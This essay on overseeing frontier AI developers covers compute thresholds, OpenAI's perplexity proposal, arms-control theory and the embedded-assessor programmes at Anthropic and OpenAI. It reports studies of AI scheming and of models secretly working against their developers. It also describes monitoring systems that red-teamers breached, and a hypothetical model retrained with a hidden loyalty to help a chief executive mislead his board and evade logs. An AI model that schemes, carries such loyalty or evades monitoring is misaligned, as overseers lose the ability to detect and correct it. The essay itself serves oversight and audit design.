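A conspiracy among soldiers is usually easier to detect than one among AI systems, because the plotters must recruit people one at a time and any of them may report it. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. But an overseer with access to the model itself can check it in ways a general cannot check a soldier, by running identical copies through a million simulated emergencies, examining its internals and comparing it with last month's version. These checks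 are useful only if the company gives the overseer the model it actually uses, rather than a clean copy prepared for inspection.

### Computing power as a proxy

Data centres are at least easy to find, because they are huge, need building permits and power lines, and have cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Researchers use this evidence to estimate how many chips a developer has, which is the closest equivalent to counting tanks. These estimates help show who could be training the most capable models, and the number of chips limits how many copies of a model anyone can run at once.

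Lawmakers have also relied on computing power. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. These thresholds are easy to check and hard to dispute, but the capabilities that a given amount of computing can produce keep changing.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 to estimate this change. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If *C* is the amount needed today and *h* is the halving time in months, the amount needed after *t* months is

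*C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If the computation needed halves every eight months, a model that once took 10^26 calculations to train would take about 1.25 × 10^25 after two years, an eighth as many. With a halving time of fourteen months it would take nearly a third as many, and with five months about one twenty-eighth. In all three cases, the model would fall below California's threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold regularly, but the estimates vary too widely for her to know by how much.

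Gains in training efficiency make it easier for a leader to hide a private project. A training run that would have filled a data centre two years earlier might now take an eighth of it, little enough to pass as an ordinary experiment. The private project would still be behind the company's main effort, which uses the same improvements on far more chips, but the leader may not need the best model in the world to mislead a board.

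Anthropic's acceleration is a more direct sign that computation is becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, so an observer who watched only the company's data centres would have missed it. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

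Computing power still matters a great deal. Ho and colleagues found that its growth contributed more to progress over the period they studied than better methods did, and a leading model can't be trained on a few hundred chips. But the size of a data centre is only a rough guide to what the models inside it can do, and it becomes less reliable every year.

### What theories of arms control predict

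Governments have often failed to solve similar problems with one another's weapons. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) points out that war is costly, so two governments that agreed on who would win could both do better by settling on roughly what the war would have produced. One reason they fight anyway, he argues, is that each has private information about its own strength or determination and an incentive to misrepresent it.

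Suppose a chief executive and a board are in dispute over who controls a company's strongest model. If they fight, he wins with probability *p*, and each side loses a tenth of the value at stake by fighting. He will accept any settlement that gives him a share greater than *p* − 0.1, and the board will concede any share less than *p* + 0.1, so if they agree on *p*, some deal always suits both. But suppose he knows that AI can do most of the engineers' work and puts *p* at 0.8, while the directors think he would be helpless without the engineers and put it at 0.4. He will insist on at least 0.7, and they will offer at most 0.5. No settlement satisfies both sides, so they fight, and the directors probably lose. They would not have fought if they had known what he knew.

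A chief executive can't resolve this uncertainty by telling overseers how capable his models are, because a weaker chief executive would make the same claim. He may also not want to tell them if he expects to be stronger in six months. Fearon's argument implies that overseers will learn little from what leaders say about their models unless a false statement would hurt the leader who made it. It also implies that developers will describe the same model to investors as very powerful and to regulators as thoroughly manageable.

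*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why governments often refuse inspection, the obvious remedy for hidden capabilities. An inspection must reveal enough to show that the inspected side is keeping the agreement, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. If no inspection can do both, no agreement is possible. Iraq's rulers in the 1990s had reason to fear that inspectors looking for forbidden weapons would also learn where the leadership and its defences were.

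The theory predicts particular trouble for AI because knowing which training method improved a model may be most of what a rival needs to copy it, whereas a count of missile silos doesn't teach a rival how to build a missile. Anthropic's agreement with METR ran into this problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drove the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

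A chief executive who says that security prevents his own directors from seeing the usage records is giving a good reason, but a leader with something to hide could give the same one. The theory that checking conflicts with secrecy concerns enemies, and a board or a court is not a rival developer. A director who learns Anthropic's training methods can't do much with them except leak them. The conflict should therefore be milder inside a company than between companies, or between the United States and China, which is part of the case for assessors who work inside. Directors should be much less ready to accept the security argument than they would be if a competitor had asked for the records.

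In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two properties decide whether governments can control a technology with both civilian and military uses. The first is how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian use. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the wider economy and the armed forces, because inspectors who must look everywhere will see many unrelated secrets. Control is hardest when the two uses are difficult to distinguish and the technology is widespread.

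Civilian and military uses of enriched uranium are fairly easy to tell apart, since reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, weapons use about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. Proper and improper uses of AI are harder to tell apart, because the same model can plan a product launch or a campaign to divide the board, on the same chips and in much the same words. To know which it was used for, an overseer would have to read records that also contain customers' data and the company's research. Outsiders will therefore probably find it easier to agree on rules about things they can check, such as whether a log of all use exists and is open to named directors, than on rules about what counts as a proper purpose.

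### Armies have been misjudged too

Estimates of military strength have sometimes been as wrong as any that overseers of AI are likely to make. In the late 1950s American officials warned of a "missile gap", expecting the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961 American intelligence used satellite photographs to put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The error lasted for years and influenced a presidential election. Satellites could correct it because missiles that size need launch sites, which show up in photographs, but no comparable tool can reveal an AI model's capabilities.

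The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer parallel. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them, partly in institutes that did ordinary medical research. Western governments suspected something, especially after anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but satellites could photograph only the buildings, not the work inside. Those governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. If AI systems had been doing his work, there might have been no one to defect and reveal it.

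Iraq misled foreign observers into first underestimating and later overestimating its weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a much larger nuclear weapons programme than foreign intelligence agencies had believed existed. Before the invasion of 2003, American intelligence concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators afterwards found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about his weapons partly because he wanted Iran to fear them, which is the kind of misrepresentation Fearon described.

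Armies are not easy to observe either. Governments have been reasonably good at counting large objects but bad at judging research programmes and intentions, which make up almost all of an AI developer.

Many people study AI developers more closely than spies could study the Soviet army. Millions of customers use the released models, and some publish careful tests within hours of a release. Competitors hire one another's engineers. A company therefore has difficulty hiding a weakness in a product or keeping a method secret for long. But customers see only what the company sells them. Competitors know less than one might expect, since Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expected the figures he was publishing to give OpenAI's rivals a clearer picture of its position. A rival that heard of a chief executive's private use of a model would have no authority to stop it, though it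 could tell someone who did.

### OpenAI's proposal to publish a measure

Pachocki published those figures on 22 November 2026 to persuade developers to adopt a common measure of progress. The measure is perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, before any later training turns it into a useful assistant. If the model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

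log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and lower is better. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37 per cent, and GPT-4 about 40 per cent. At about 0.76, or 47 per cent, a model began producing what Pachocki called groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

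He wants developers to set limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure because it reflects what the training achieved, including improvements in method. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason.

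No one can predict from the score what a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Anyone who set a limit at 0.70 would therefore be guessing where the danger begins.

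Mint's *Explained* lists other problems with perplexity that Pachocki himself acknowledged. It doesn't reflect anything developers do after the first stage of training, including teaching a model to reason step by step. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them. An overseer who relied on perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI hardly advanced in those years, although its models became far more capable. Perplexity also cannot fall below a certain level, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what that level is. Pachocki expects that near this level, small improvements in the score will accompany large gains in ability.

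Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first scores a loss of 0.8 per token and the second scores 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing by the length of the passage instead, which would solve this problem. But the companies would still be using different test texts. OpenAI uses a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so few outsiders can repeat the measurement.

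Microsoft could, because it has access to that code and splits text in the same way. It reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 model, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case. thezvi urged Anthropic to publish its scores too, but noted that securities law might make that risky until the quiet period after its share offering ends on 14 December.

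In Fearon's terms, OpenAI's disclosure is more believable than an ordinary announcement because it helped competitors. That doesn't prove the numbers are right, since a good score also impresses investors, and a company could publish one model's score while withholding a better one's. Pachocki did include an unreleased internal model, which is the most useful part of the disclosure for anyone worried about capture. But even accurate scores for every model would show only what the models can do. A board would still have to find out who was using them, for what, and on whose behalf.

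PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. So for now, a developer that accepts the proposal has agreed only to publish a number it calculates itself.

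## What outside assessors can see inside an AI developer

An embedded assessor is an outside researcher who works inside a developer with access to its systems and reports on them. Such an assessor could check OpenAI's perplexity scores and much else. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up programmes for embedded assessors in the autumn of 2026 to help find dangerous behaviour by AI models. It is unclear whether these assessors could also catch a chief executive misusing a model.

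### Five kinds of access

Outsiders used to see very little. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported that in 2024 more than 200 researchers asked developers to let them test public products without fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes that work as informal pilots and research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

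Developers have since opened more of their work to outsiders.

| Access | What the assessor examines | What it can reveal about the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Answers from the released product | Very little, beyond a crude bias towards the company or its leader |
| Pre-release model | Answers from a model that only insiders can use | How powerful a tool the leadership already has |
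| Training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | The examples and rewards that shaped the model, and how its behaviour changed | Whether someone trained a hidden loyalty into that model |
| Logs of internal use | Users' instructions and the model's actions | Who uses the strongest models and for what, if the logs are complete |
| Conversations with staff | What employees know and are willing to say | Projects, models or users missing from the records |

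Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarizes a typical pre-release test. In July 2026 Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other recent OpenAI models. It found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. The result would have been the same whether one person or thousands inside OpenAI could use the model.

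For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. The companies approved which private facts METR could disclose but, according to METR, had no editorial control. A director could learn from such a report that a company's staff have a much stronger model than its customers do, but she would be relying on the company to have told METR about all its models.

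Logs can be incomplete, and there may be too many to read. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked inside OpenAI to examine the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

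Staff can tell an assessor about gaps in the records, such as a project that appears in no document. That may be more useful than another thousand transcripts, but the assessor has to be able to talk to the staff. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it used interviews with key employees as well as internal documents and written answers.

### The promises of September 2026

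On 12 September, Dario Amodei published a plan to slow AI development. Its first step is embedded evaluators, who he said should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Both companies privately asked for more control than this. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October because they feared assessors would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe the assessors and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not ask to approve whole reports.

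The developers' fear of leaks was reasonable. METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents at METR in 2026, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an employee who watches interviews to protect trade secrets would also deter interviewees from talking about the chief executive.

### Anthropic's programme

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.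 Other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR's right to write about practices could help detect capture, since exempting a chief executive from monitoring would be one such practice.

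Other assessors get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic plans an intermediate tier of assessors who would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could challenge.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later, but an accusation against Amodei would test the relationship more.

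The redaction rules have also been tested. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the November report on its accelerating research, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

Another of Anthropic's assessors, Faculty, has a conflict of interest. Anthropic says it wants assessors with no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. If Faculty's staff reported serious misconduct at Anthropic, Accenture could lose a valuable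 partner.

### OpenAI's pilot of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations a month after Anthropic.

| Organization | What it assesses | What OpenAI lets it examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff |
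| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own analysis platform |

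Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi reproduces the four claims they will test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt. Transluce has six weeks, and a further assessment of about eight weeks is intended for early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. It has also agreed in principle to a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled the scope.

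Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can't tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a leader could most easily reserve for their own use.

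Stricter rules apply to what Apollo learns from employees. Apollo can publish such information only if it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps gossip out of a public report, but it also means that if Apollo can't independently confirm an employee's account of misconduct by OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI would have to attest to the account before Apollo could publish it.

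OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report a secret project would therefore risk revealing herself to management by asking for a meeting.

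### The critics and OpenAI's reply

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an assessor might see staff discussing a problem that nobody had thought to mention.

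Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the teams too. thezvi complained that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, an objection that bears more directly on the leadership.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. The three said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, and outsiders can't judge whether it was right to fire them. But the dismissals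 may discourage remaining employees from speaking freely to assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier, also without an established standard to follow.

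Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded programmes. Google and Meta took part in METR's risk report, Apollo has tested Meta's Muse Spark, and METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have provided access for its work. Their leaders also signed the White House accord, which does not specify how independent assessments should work. Assessors would be especially useful at Meta and SpaceX, whose chief executives can choose their own directors, but those executives could also dismiss the assessors most easily.

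### Could an assessor catch the chief executive?

Apollo looks for models that work against their developer's intentions, but a chief executive's private project would probably involve a model that does exactly what he tells it.

Suppose a chief executive and two engineers copy the company's best model, retrain the copy to help him mislead the directors, and run it on 1,000 chips, calling the work a stress test. Assessors working on Apollo's terms would examine only agreed models and talk only to approved staff, so they would probably never find the project. Assessors working on METR's terms at Anthropic would have a better chance, because they could ask about an odd entry in the records and an uneasy engineer could approach them. But they would have only the same access as the company's risk teams, so they wouldn't see the project if the chief executive had hidden it from those teams.

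To find a private project, assessors would need records of who gave which instructions to the models and to the systems that train them. The records need to identify users because assessors cannot read every session. If employees hold 10 million sessions with internal models in three months, and 50 belong to the project, assessors who read 6,000 at random have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one of the 50. With names, they can instead read every session by the most senior executives and by the engineers who can copy models.

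He might keep the project out of the log, so the assessors would also need to compare the log with something he can't easily alter, such as chip use. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the log accounts for 99 per cent of them, the missing 720,000 equal 1,000 chips running all month. Broken or idle machines could explain a gap of that size, so assessors would have to examine the machines as well as the total.

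The log itself needs protection. A company can add to each entry a short code calculated from all the entries before it, and give the latest code to an outsider every day. If anyone later alters an old entry, the recalculated codes will no longer match the outsider's copies. The monitoring that developers have now is easier to evade. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and at OpenAI, in which researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities both times. A chief executive who can give orders to the monitoring team may be able to evade these systems without exploiting a vulnerability.

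To detect a hidden loyalty, assessors need different records. They should first confirm that the model they are testing is the one in use, by comparing codes calculated from the two files. They then need a history of every training run that produced the model, including the data, the rewards and who approved each change. An unexplained run may be a better clue than the model's answers, since testers may never try the situation that triggers the loyalty. The training data that OpenAI is making available to Apollo could help, as could Goodfire's study of models' internals. But assessors would have to measure loyalty against the company's published rules, because a model that obeyed a corrupt chief executive might pass a test based on the developer's intentions.

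Assessors must also be able to keep their access after they become suspicious. Developers choose their assessors and decide whether to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofits behind the Hugging Face investigation, acknowledged this pressure. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. A multi-year contract that the developer could end only for a stated cause would reduce the pressure.

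Employees who talk to assessors need protection too. California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover conversations with an embedded assessor, because the assessor is neither an official nor a colleague. A developer could extend the act's protection to these conversations by contract.

Finally, assessors need someone outside management to whom they can report suspected misconduct privately. Publishing a suspicion before it is proved could ruin an innocent executive, but if the assessors tell no one until they have proof, the misconduct might succeed in the meantime. At OpenAI they could go to the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic to the trustees, but neither company has publicly described a procedure for this. Assessors would also need a public authority to report to if the directors sided with the chief executive.

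American auditors of listed companies have had a procedure of this kind since 1995. An auditor who finds a probable illegal act must make sure that the board's audit committee knows. If the act is serious and the company does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board does not, the auditor must send its own report to the commission, even if it resigns.

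### When the company pays its auditor

Financial auditors have legal duties and long experience, but they have still missed or tolerated enormous frauds. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had a lot to lose by challenging Enron's accounts, and it approved them until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public body to inspect auditors and restricting what else they could sell to the companies they audit. It also gave the board's audit committee the power to hire the auditor, though the company still pays the fee.

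A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies don't choose or pay their own auditors. Factories there normally did both, and the auditors who measured their pollution tended to report figures just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, describes the trial, which randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

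METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it can't do this work without access, which only the developers can give. A public office could remove that dependence by assigning assessors to companies, as the Gujarat trial did, though few organizations have the skills to do the assessments and most of them already work with the developers.

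The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in 2020 shows why assessors should also get evidence from third parties. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. The Financial Times reported that EY relied for several years on documents from the company and a trustee, instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. An assessor could similarly ask an AI developer's cloud suppliers how many chips the developer was using and compare the answer with the developer's log.

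Anthropic prefers to compare its assessors with the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that the assessors are fewer. Security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Another difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But even bank examiners need somebody to act on their findings. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023.

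### What nuclear inspectors could not see

Assessors who may examine only the models that an AI developer has agreed to show them are in much the same position as nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991. The inspectors worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and they mostly examined what Iraq had declared. They regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked secretly on a weapon in other buildings there. Governments that accept a protocol the agency adopted in 1997 must open more places to inspectors at short notice and let them take environmental samples.

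Nuclear inspectors also can't rely on totals alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore adds cameras, and seals that show when someone has opened a container. Assessors who add up chip-hours have the same problem with small errors in large totals, so they would need protected logs as well.

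Governments can reject individual inspectors, as OpenAI can reject individual assessors. But the inspectors work for an international agency whose board can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council. In December 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. Other governments knew within days that something was wrong, though they did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. A developer shutting down a log or sending its assessors home could be just as clear a warning, provided the assessors were free to report it at once to someone with the power to act.
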